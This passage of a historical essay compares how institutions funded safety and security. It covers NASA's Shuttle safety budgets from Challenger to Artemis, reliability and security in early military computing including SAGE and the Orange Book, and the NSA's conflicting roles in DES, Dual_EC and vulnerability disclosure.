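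GAO recommended giving the whole safety budget to the headquarters safety office, but NASA refused. It argued that project managers were responsible for safety and might leave it to headquarters if they no longer paid for it. It also thought that safety staff stayed focused on the most important work because they had to defend their funding requests. The safety managers at one center, Goddard, agreed and said they had never had trouble getting money. GAO found no case in which the existing arrangement had made safety work less effective, but it objected that a manager short of money would have both a motive and the means to weaken oversight.

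### Cuts in the 1990s

In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of cutting the Shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was responding to a perception that it had overreacted to *Challenger* and built a bloated safety program. The end of the Cold War had also removed the main political reason for human spaceflight.

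The cuts continued under Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator from 1992 to 2001, whose slogan was "faster, better, cheaper." In 1995, an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, an Apollo veteran, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended shrinking its safety and quality offices without reducing safety. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the word "mature" suggested complacency. NASA followed most of Kraft's advice and in 1996 gave much of the Shuttle's operation, including many safety inspections, to a single contractor.

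The board's figures can be used to check whether safety spending fell in years without accidents. They don't include a separate count of safety staff. The closest thing to a safety budget is the money for upgrades, although some upgrades only replaced obsolete equipment.

| Fiscal year | Shuttle budget, $ millions | Upgrades, $ millions | Upgrades as share of budget | NASA and contractor staff | NASA staff only |
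|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 3,772 | 455 | 12.0% | 27,538 | 3,324 |
| 1995 | 3,155 | 247 | 7.8% | 25,346 | 2,959 |
| 1997 | 2,961 | 216 | 7.3% | 19,476 | 2,195 |
| 1999 | 2,998 | 175 | 5.8% | 18,068 | 1,777 |
| 2000 | 2,984 | 239 | 8.0% | 17,851 | 1,786 |
| 2002 | 3,270 | 380 | 11.6% | 17,462 | 1,718 |

People usually describe safety spending as surging after an accident, then being cut after some quiet years. The growth in staff after 1986 and the decline in the 1990s fit this pattern well. The upgrade budget fell by 61 percent between 1994 and 1999, much faster than the budget as a whole, although more than two-thirds of that drop came in 1995. Headquarters staff working on the Shuttle fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2002.

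But spending on upgrades began to recover in 2000, three years before the next fatal accident. A flight in July 1999 had two close calls. NASA decided that December to stop shrinking the Shuttle workforce, and in March 2000 an independent team that Goldin had appointed warned that cost cutting was eroding the Shuttle's safety. GAO (2000) pointed out that the flight rate would have to double to build the International Space Station, with far fewer people than in 1995. A near miss can therefore have some of the same effect as an accident. The recovery was weak, however. In its 2002 budget request, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on upgrades over five years, but it cut this to $1.220 billion a year later because operating costs were rising.

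### *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers saw it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit but could not get them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and it broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

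The Columbia board had expected a much stronger safety organization than the one the Rogers Commission had described, but it found that NASA had never adopted the central funding for safety that GAO recommended in 1990. Each program still "bought" safety services from the centers, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check. The Shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. One safety official in Houston held four roles, including representing the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters, and so was partly responsible for checking his or her own work.

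The board contrasted this with the separate technical authorities in the Navy's submarine programs. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Some of that difference probably comes from the rockets, since the Air Force may have used more proven models.

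Money was only part of the board's explanation. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and found that staff had difficulty getting dissenting opinions up through the agency's hierarchy. With a separate budget, safety staff could have investigated the foam more easily, but many of them had also accepted the risk it posed.

Before the Shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, NASA set up an engineering and safety center with its own funding, so its experts could investigate a problem without asking the program to pay. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the energy of the recovery would "inevitably dissipate over time."

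### Were the cuts removing waste?

An organization that has just had a fatal accident may well add inspections that do little good, so later cuts may be sensible. Some evidence from NASA supports this. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the first round of savings came mostly from efficiencies and had no significant effect on what the program could do. GAO reported in 1996 that the Shuttle program was communicating information about risks much better than before *Challenger*. NASA flew 87 missions between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents without losing anyone.

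Those 87 flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers Feynman cited had estimated, the chance of completing them all safely was 42 percent (0.99⁸⁷ ≈ 0.42). At 1 in 50, it was still 17 percent. A manager could not have told from the flight record alone whether the cuts had removed waste or safety protections.

It is also hard to tell from the work itself, because good protection often involves doing the same job twice. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, a government team and a contractor's team both checked each Shuttle before launch. In 1995, José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that removing this duplication was the biggest threat to crews since *Challenger*. NASA could have tested his claim by counting the serious faults that the first team missed and the second team found.

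The size of the cuts depended more on the space station than on any such test. In 1994, the White House budget office ruled that overruns on the station had to come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. In fiscal 1997, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station, nearly as much as it spent on Shuttle upgrades that year. Over the decade, the Shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. Some of the first cuts probably removed waste, but by 2000 some technical areas depended on a single expert, and NASA's leaders had concluded that the cuts had gone too far.

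### Artemis

NASA faced another question about a known flaw in Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. When the uncrewed Orion capsule came back from its first trip around the Moon in December 2022, charred material had broken off its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA investigated for two years and announced in December 2024 that trapped gas had built up inside the material and cracked it.

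The capsule for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, already had a shield of the same material. Replacing it would have meant another long delay, so NASA kept it and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the conditions that had caused the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, argued that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to put people on board. In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and brought them back safely.

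One successful flight can't settle the argument, since a flight with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster will usually succeed. Still, NASA was more careful with the heat shield than it had been with the O-rings. It delayed the next flight until it had an explanation and had outside experts review that explanation.

NASA lost nearly 4,000 employees in 2025, more than a fifth of its civil service workforce, mostly through a government-wide offer of paid leave to people who agreed to resign. It is unclear from this total how many of them worked on safety. But because employees decided whether to leave, NASA had limited control over which skills it lost.

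In September 2025, members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the lander for Artemis III, a version of SpaceX's Starship, could be years late for the Moon landing planned for 2027. In its annual report, published in February 2026, the panel urged NASA to reconsider the mission because it combined too many operations that nobody had tried before. NASA was under competitive pressure to go ahead, since China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Later in February, NASA turned Artemis III into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, planned for 2028.

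## Reliability bought and security postponed in early military computing

A decade before Apollo, the Air Force was already buying duplicate equipment for its air-defense computers. It had little choice, because a computer that failed every day could not direct interceptors toward Soviet bombers. Protecting secrets in military computers was easier to put off. In 1970, experts told the Defense Department that no existing computer could safely hold classified files while serving people without clearances. In 1976, the Air Force's main attempt to build such a computer ran out of money.

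### Keeping the computer running

MIT began the Whirlwind computer for the Navy in 1945 and finished it in 1951. By then, the Air Force wanted to use it for air defense. Radar stations would send their readings to the computer, which would track each bomber and work out where fighters could intercept it. Whirlwind contained thousands of vacuum tubes, and one bad tube could stop it or corrupt its results.

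Ordinary vacuum tubes wore out too quickly. Engineers traced much of the problem to silicon in the metal parts, according to History of Information's *More Reliable Vacuum Tubes Designed for Digital Circuits are Produced*, and manufacturers began making longer-lasting tubes for computers. MIT's technicians also looked for tubes that were about to fail by varying the supply voltage while the computer ran test programs, a routine called marginal checking. A weak tube caused an error, so they could replace it before it failed in normal use. Daggett and Rich (1953), in *Diagnostic Programs and Marginal Checking in Whirlwind I Computer*, reported that marginal checking "vastly reduces" the failure rate, although it could not prevent sudden faults such as short circuits.

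The memory, another weak point, stored data as spots of electric charge in special tubes that cost about $1,000 each. michalbrennek's *Whirlwind I (MIT, 1944-1959)* gives a secondhand estimate that replacing them cost $32,000 a month, or about 38 percent of a budget of roughly $1 million a year. According to Dr. Dobb's, MIT replaced the tubes in 1953 with magnetic cores, tiny rings that each held one binary digit. The tubes had also been about four times slower than planned, so the new memory improved capability as well as reliability.

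With the old memory, Whirlwind could run 35 hours a week and was usable for 90 percent of that time, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 14th*. But an air-defense computer has to run around the clock, and if it were usable only 90 percent of the time, it would be down for almost 17 hours a week.

MIT's engineers logged the stoppages and the time lost to each. Their *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System* (1955) attributed 37 percent of stoppages but only 12 percent of lost time to computer alarms. Failures caused by weak design took longer to fix than other kinds. The engineers could therefore tell which improvements would save the most time.

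The Air Force's air-defense network, SAGE, grew out of this work and entered service in 1958. Each SAGE center had two computers, and a speaker at the Computer History Museum (2017) said each used a million watts. One directed the defense while the other stood ready to take over. The designers aimed for no unscheduled downtime, according to *Reliability of an Air Defense Computing System* (Nienburg, 1956).

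Suppose each computer had been available 90 percent of the time, like Whirlwind, and the two had failed independently:

**chance that at least one is working = 1 − 0.1² = 0.99**

If the two computers failed independently, the second would have cut expected downtime from 876 hours a year to about 88. The real benefit depended on how often one event, such as a power failure or a programming error, stopped both. The spare also let technicians do marginal checking without interrupting the defense. In a companion paper, Astrahan and Walters (1956) described a version of this checking that the computer ran automatically.

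The Air Force was therefore buying twice as many computers as the work required. According to O'Reilly's *Failure or Success?*, critics called the equipment "gold plated." By 1958 the main threat was already shifting from bombers to missiles, which SAGE could not stop, so the Air Force had paid for very high reliability in a system whose job was becoming less important.

### Parts for the Minuteman missile

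A missile has little room for duplicate components, so the Minuteman program concentrated on making each part reliable. The missile had to be ready at the first sign of an attack, but its gyroscopes took hours to warm up. Much of its electronics therefore had to run continuously underground, perhaps for years.

Suppose a guidance system has 10,000 parts, all of which must work, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a year. The system has a 37 percent chance of running for the year without a failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that to 99 percent, the manufacturer must cut each part's chance of failure to 1 in 1,000,000.

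Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (1960) reports that Autonetics, which built the guidance system, planned to station its own specialists in every supplier's factory. Autonetics gave each component a serial number and kept a record of how the supplier had made it. Univac, a later subcontractor, tapped diodes while monitoring them for momentary short circuits, and shook other components next to a microphone to detect loose particles. In an account published by the VIP Club, former Univac engineers recalled that screening for Minuteman was even more intensive.

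New capability could still undermine this work. According to another VIP Club account, the prime contractor gave Univac a list of parts that had proved reliable in earlier Minuteman missiles, but Univac could use hardly any of the listed semiconductors because its design needed newer ones.

### Sharing a computer

Defense agencies had protected classified data by locking the computer in a vault and running one job at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. Programmers no longer had to wait hours to find out whether a program worked, but different users' data now sat in the same memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) attributes much of MIT's interest in time-sharing to its work on air defense.

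In 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that designers had to treat users' programs as hostile. He noted that several products stopped one program from writing in another's memory but not from reading it. An illegal write could crash another customer's program and prompt complaints, but an illegal read left the data unchanged, so its owner might never find out.

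Military sponsors also funded reliability before security, because they noticed outages sooner than security breaches. When an air-defense computer stopped, everyone in the center knew at once, and engineers could count the lost minutes. A spy who copied a file left the original in place, so a computer with no security could seem to be working perfectly.

The Defense Department took up computer security in 1967, after a contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer it was using for a classified aircraft. The department had no policy for this and set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a clearance, but not an open one. The report was classified, so few people outside the national security agencies could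 read it, and it seems to have had no immediate effect on spending.

The Air Force still wanted shared computers. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which mostly carried ordinary cargo but occasionally flew secret missions. It wanted to use one computer for both, and some of that computer's users would have no clearance.

### The $8 million proposal

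In 1972, Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division asked a panel led by James Anderson, a computer consultant, to find a way to secure shared computers. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), called for urgent research and development. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the panel proposed an $8 million program and estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year in inefficiency.

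The panel knew the danger was real because teams the government had hired to break into its own systems had succeeded every time. Schell recalled that some system owners had spent millions of dollars on security "to no real avail." If a team failed to get in, that might only mean it lacked skill or imagination.

Anderson's panel therefore wanted to replace patching with a security kernel, a small program that would check every attempt to use data. If the kernel worked, mistakes in the rest of the operating system could not expose classified files. An early demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions, few enough for experts to examine them all.

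The Air Force did fund some of this. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, worked out the rules a kernel should enforce. One obvious rule was that a user with a Secret clearance could not read a Top Secret file. They also barred a program reading a Top Secret file from writing to a Secret one, because a spy might have hidden instructions in the program to copy the Top Secret contents into the Secret file. The Air Force also bought a version of Multics, a time-sharing system from Honeywell, that labeled files by classification.

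The most ambitious project, Guardian, was to rebuild Multics around a kernel. The Air Force, Honeywell and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded it, but Air Force headquarters never fully supported it. Lipner writes that some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The funding collapsed in 1976, when the redesign had barely started.

By the panel's figures, the $8 million program would cost less than one year's savings, even if the true loss was only a tenth of the estimate. But the proposed budget was probably far too small, since a single secure system later cost $23 million. The Air Force could also manage without the research by buying separate computers for classified work or by clearing every user, which was wasteful but didn't stop any missions. Another reason, MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest, is that Air Force leaders may have seen computer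 security as a problem for the whole Defense Department.

ARPA and the NSA kept other research going, with mixed results. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel but never finished. A secure military network called Autodin II fell two and a half years behind schedule, and the Defense Department canceled it in 1982.

### The Orange Book

In the late 1970s, Stephen Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research, persuaded the Defense Department to try a cheaper approach in which manufacturers would build secure computers at their own expense and the government would grade them. An evaluation center opened at the NSA in 1981 and published its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover, in 1983. The final version is dated December 1985 (NIST, 1985).

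The lowest grade, D, meant minimal protection. Each higher grade added security features, stronger evidence that they worked, or both. The table shows the main requirements and the number of evaluations Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998. Some products appear more than once because the center evaluated several versions.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
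| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the model | 4 |

The center expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work upward as government demand grew, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. The expectation had seemed reasonable because, as O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* points out, a standard quickly becomes important when the government both writes it and is one of the largest buyers of products that meet it.

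The purchasing rules worked best for the lower security grades. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2 by 1992. Most manufacturers were already submitting their standard operating systems for that grade, so agencies could comply by buying ordinary products.

Agencies often asked for the higher security grades and then waived the requirement. Evaluation could take years, and by the time a product passed, it was expensive and out of date. Agencies bought newer, less secure computers instead, which left manufacturers with fewer sales over which to spread their costs. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 grade, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, and the company settled for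 B3.

### Digital's secure kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, a major computer manufacturer, came close to selling an A1 system for its popular VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. To prevent tampering with the code, the developers worked in a locked laboratory and kept their main computer in a locked cage inside it, disconnected from the company's network.

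Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the system could earn an A1 grade. But the VAX models it ran on were by then slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, Digital had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. Customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations, so fewer of them needed a secure time-sharing system.

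Digital canceled the product in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that the company would lose less by canceling it than by selling it, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. The problem was partly export controls, which made it hard to sell B3 and A1 systems even to close NATO allies. The government was asking companies to invest in highly secure products while limiting who could buy them.

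Highly assured systems had a better chance when the government paid for development. Blacker, a set of devices built to protect a military data network, received its A1 grade in 1991 after five years of evaluation. LOCK, another government project, led to a system that military sites were using by the mid-1990s to pass email between networks with different classifications. Unlike Digital, the contractors on these projects did not have to recover their costs from sales.

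### Was the security work premature?

GAO argued in the 1970s that absolute security was rarely practical because of its cost, and that agencies should stop adding protection once breaking in would cost an attacker more than the attacker would gain. On this view, the Air Force was right not to spend heavily on methods that didn't yet work.

The technology of the time supports the objection. In the early 1980s, a trained specialist could prove only about two to six lines of code correct a day. At that rate, one person working 250 days a year would have needed between 7 and 20 years to prove a kernel of 10,000 lines, about the size of SCOMP's. The Orange Book therefore required proof only of the design, so a mistake in the code could still make a system with a proven design insecure.

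The rules also caused problems. The Navy tried them on a message system and found that they made the system almost unusable. A print program, for example, had to handle files at every level, so designers had to exempt it from the ban on writing to a lower level. Somebody then had to check the code of each exempted program.

Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, used LOCK's time sheets to measure the cost of high assurance. Formal specifications and proofs added 58 percent to the labor on the security-critical software. Together with extra checks on the encryption software, they added 26 percent to the labor on the whole software project. Peters had guessed in 1967 that a secure operating system would cost at most 10 percent more. The formal work found 68 percent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. But in the email system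 that followed, only 14 percent of all detected flaws were a kind that formal methods could catch.

An extra 26 percent was still modest compared with the Air Force's decision to buy two computers for every SAGE center. The comparison is rough, since Smith's figure leaves out hardware and the cost of delay, but it suggests that price alone doesn't explain why sponsors treated reliability and security differently. A second computer also gave them an immediate, measurable benefit, whereas a security proof reduced a risk that nobody could measure, and it might not have covered the flaw that mattered.

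Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it diverted researchers into features and paperwork that customers didn't want. He had canceled Digital's kernel, so he was partly defending his own decision, but he had also helped review the Orange Book and spent years trying to build a system that met its requirements. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer notes that the grades applied to standalone computers, just as computers were being networked. In the late 1990s, the United States and its allies replaced the Orange Book with a shared international standard, the Common Criteria. Products that passed those evaluations were no harder to attack than others. In 2014, the American program stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit didn't justify the cost.

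None of this justifies the 1976 cutoff. People discovered many of the practical problems only when they tried to build secure systems, and a steadier program might have found them before manufacturers committed their own money.

### Purchasing rules since 2021

The federal government returned to purchasing rules after Russian hackers got into several agencies through an update to SolarWinds network software in 2020. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 called for security standards for the software agencies buy. In 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers had stated in writing that they followed secure development practices. This was far cheaper than an Orange Book evaluation, but agencies had to rely mainly on the producer's word.

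In January 2025, President Biden ordered contract rules that would have made producers submit evidence for the government to check. President Trump dropped that plan in June. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for written statements, calling it burdensome. Agencies may still ask for them, but each now decides what evidence of security to require.

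## Attack and defense in one agency in government cryptography

The National Security Agency, which graded secure computers under the Orange Book, also had the job of intercepting and decoding other countries' messages. NSA (2026) describes its field as covering both this work, called foreign signals intelligence, and cybersecurity. Its protective work is security rather than safety. The AEC's two jobs often competed for money and time, but the NSA's can conflict over a single discovery.

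### Using a weakness or fixing it

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in software that a foreign army and an American bank both use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the fix will protect the bank but also shut the agency out of the army's computers. If the agency keeps quiet, the bank stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The problem was smaller when each government built its own cipher machines, because a flaw in a Soviet machine endangered no Americans.

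For about five years, the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency warned Microsoft after somebody stole the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted hospitals across England. Many victims had not installed the patch, so earlier disclosure would have given them more time but might not have protected them all.

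Federal agencies settle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments argue for disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret. The White House published the rules in November 2017. The NSA provides the secretariat, and the rules exempt some flaws that the government obtained under confidentiality agreements. In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its own review. That figure counts all flaws equally, although one flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure products.

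### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards asked the public for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It got few responses and asked again in August 1974. IBM, which had been developing encryption for cash machines, submitted the winning design. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates because hardly anyone else in the government had the expertise. The agency decided not to submit its own cipher. Its official Dickie George explained in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that people would not have trusted it.

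The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 bits, or 56 ones and zeros. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the NSA cut the key by more than half. An earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. According to a declassified NSA history, however, the agency tried to persuade IBM to go from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

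At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key in a day. The table shows how long the same machine would take to try every key at the other key lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 280 trillion | 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 256 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 billion billion years |

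Most of the others at the workshop expected a slower and cheaper machine that would cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years to complete the search. The scientist's price estimate was too high. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

The agency's influence on the rest of the cipher was more helpful. DES gets most of its strength from eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. George said that the NSA "had to change the S-boxes" to withstand practical attacks. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the tables at IBM, gives the company more of the credit in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He writes that IBM's team knew by 1974 of a powerful unpublished attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and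 chose the S-boxes partly to resist it.

In this attack, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages, A and B, that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes each message with the key using an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. When the attacker compares the two results, the key cancels out:

**(A ⊕ key) ⊕ (B ⊕ key) = A ⊕ B**

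The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key. If the S-box turns that difference into the same output difference most of the time, the attacker can predict the pattern through many of the cipher's 16 rounds. Pairs of messages that fit the prediction then reveal parts of the key.

IBM's rules kept the chance of any particular output difference at or below 1 in 4 for each S-box. They also forced a pattern to pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the attacker's chance of predicting correctly is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack publicly around 1990, they estimated that breaking DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, more than most attackers could get a target to encrypt.

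IBM did not publish its design rules in the 1970s. Coppersmith explains that, after discussions with the NSA, the company decided that publishing them would reveal the attack and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries. The secrecy left other designers unprotected. Researchers used related methods in 1988 and 1990 to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

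The secrecy also made people suspect a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. It reported that the agency had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, which is hard to reconcile with George's later account. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been an odd choice if the agency knew the cipher had a trapdoor that a rival might discover.

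The committee found no government harassment of researchers, but it found that NSA officials had expressed concern to the National Science Foundation about certain cryptography grants. The foundation had agreed to let the agency help review proposals. The committee published only a short summary of its classified study, so outsiders could not check most of its evidence.

DES resisted clever attacks well, but an attacker with enough money could search for the key by trying every possibility. This suited both of the NSA's missions, because a bank's ordinary enemies could not afford the search, while a large intelligence agency might. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA built a machine to do it. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for five to ten years, but it remained a federal standard for more than 25, partly because nobody had planned for a longer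 key. DES also gave outside researchers a serious cipher to study, and the NSA soon lost its near-monopoly on expertise. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, DES did more than anything else to galvanize the field of codebreaking.

### The Dual_EC random number generator

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with random number generators. In 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

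Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which anyone can look up in the standard. At each step, the generator multiplies its secret internal number, s, by Q to produce an output and by P to produce the next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could then turn an output into the next secret:

**d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP**

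The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows d would have to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer little time. The attacker could then predict every later output and any keys made from those outputs. Without d, an attacker would have to solve a problem that was thought to be practically impossible.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in August 2007. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard anyway. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an effort to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA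 denied knowingly weakening the product.

The public evidence doesn't prove that the NSA kept d. But the agency had a motive, and one of its former research directors later called its continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 regrettable. The design was dangerous even if the agency never used d. Juniper Networks sold security equipment that used Dual_EC with a different Q, and in 2012 intruders replaced that Q with one of their own. Juniper did not announce the break-in until December 2015.

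The affair made it harder for the NSA to get even its sound designs accepted. In 2014, outside advisers urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so it would depend less on the NSA. When the NSA proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from allied countries including Germany and Japan objected, partly because of Dual_EC. In 2018, the international standards body rejected both ciphers, although nobody had found a trapdoor in either.

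### What is known of the money

No published budget divides the NSA's spending between its two missions. The closest thing is the intelligence budget request for fiscal 2013, which Snowden leaked. It included about $10.8 billion for the NSA, and newspapers reported a few of the items:

| Item, fiscal 2013 | Amount, $ millions | Share of $10.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into foreign computers and networks | 652 | 6.0% |
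| Influencing or weakening commercial encryption products | 255 | 2.4% |
| Covert purchases of software vulnerabilities | 25 | 0.2% |

Subtracting the attack items from the leaked total would not show how much the NSA spent on defense. Some of the items may overlap, and the remaining 91 percent also paid for interception, translation and analysis. A separate Defense Department program funds much of the NSA's protective work.

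In 2017, the NSA's deputy director, Rick Ledgett, confirmed to Reuters that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense, which included spying, and agreed that this was lopsided. The figure must use a narrow definition of defense, because President Obama had requested $19 billion for cybersecurity across the government for 2017. Nine times that would be $171 billion, more than twice the entire intelligence budget. Ledgett's estimate is useful as a senior official's admission that offense received far more, but it doesn't measure the share of NSA spending that went to safety.

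### Separating the missions, or merging them

After the Snowden leaks, Obama appointed a five-member review group that included a former acting director of the CIA. In December 2013, the group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It argued that one organization should not both break and protect the same systems, and that companies would cooperate more readily with defenders who did not work for a spy agency. It also wanted the government to stop undermining encryption standards and to keep flaws secret only rarely, briefly, and with senior approval.

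In February 2016, by contrast, the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced that the agency would merge its defensive directorate with its much larger signals intelligence directorate. Rogers wanted people who studied foreign hackers to work beside people who defended against them. Critics worried that the defenders would lose their own leadership and their standing with companies.

One good argument for keeping both missions together is that defenders who know how attackers work can fix flaws that others have not noticed. In 1993, NIST published an NSA design called the Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces a short fingerprint of a file. The NSA soon withdrew it and added one small step without explaining why. Five years later, academic researchers found a serious weakness in the original, and the added step made their attack much harder. A separate defensive agency would have had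 to rebuild this knowledge or depend on the codebreakers to share it. DES is weaker evidence, because IBM's designers already knew about the differential attack.

In October 2019, the NSA opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, giving defense its own leadership again. Three months later, the agency publicly took credit for reporting a Windows flaw that would have let attackers make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. In reporting the flaw, the NSA clearly chose defense over attack, and the publicity helped rebuild companies' trust. But the directorate still reports to the NSA's director, who is also responsible for spying.

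Britain chose a middle course in 2016 by creating the National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The center has its own name, head and public offices, but can draw on GCHQ's secret knowledge. In 2019, it reported a serious Windows flaw known as BlueKeep to Microsoft. GCHQ's published rules say it should disclose flaws by default, and the center's head chairs the committee that oversees those decisions. But GCHQ's director remains in charge of both attack and defense. Germany had gone further in 1991, when it turned part of its foreign intelligence service's cipher office into a civilian security agency under the interior ministry.

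### Open competition for new standards

NIST has reduced its dependence on the NSA by asking cryptographers around the world to submit ciphers and attack each other's. It chose the replacement for DES this way between 1997 and 2001, and two Belgian cryptographers designed the winning cipher.

The next competition sought cryptography that could resist quantum computers. Much of the internet relies on RSA, whose security probably rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, a more efficient alternative. A large enough quantum computer could break both. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 advised those who had not yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant methods. No standards for such methods existed, so NIST set out to create them.

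NIST had received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Researchers spent years trying to break them. In 2022, one cryptographer showed how to break a version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year, two others took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, which NIST was still considering as an additional standard. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. The main two, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on hard problems about grids of points called lattices.

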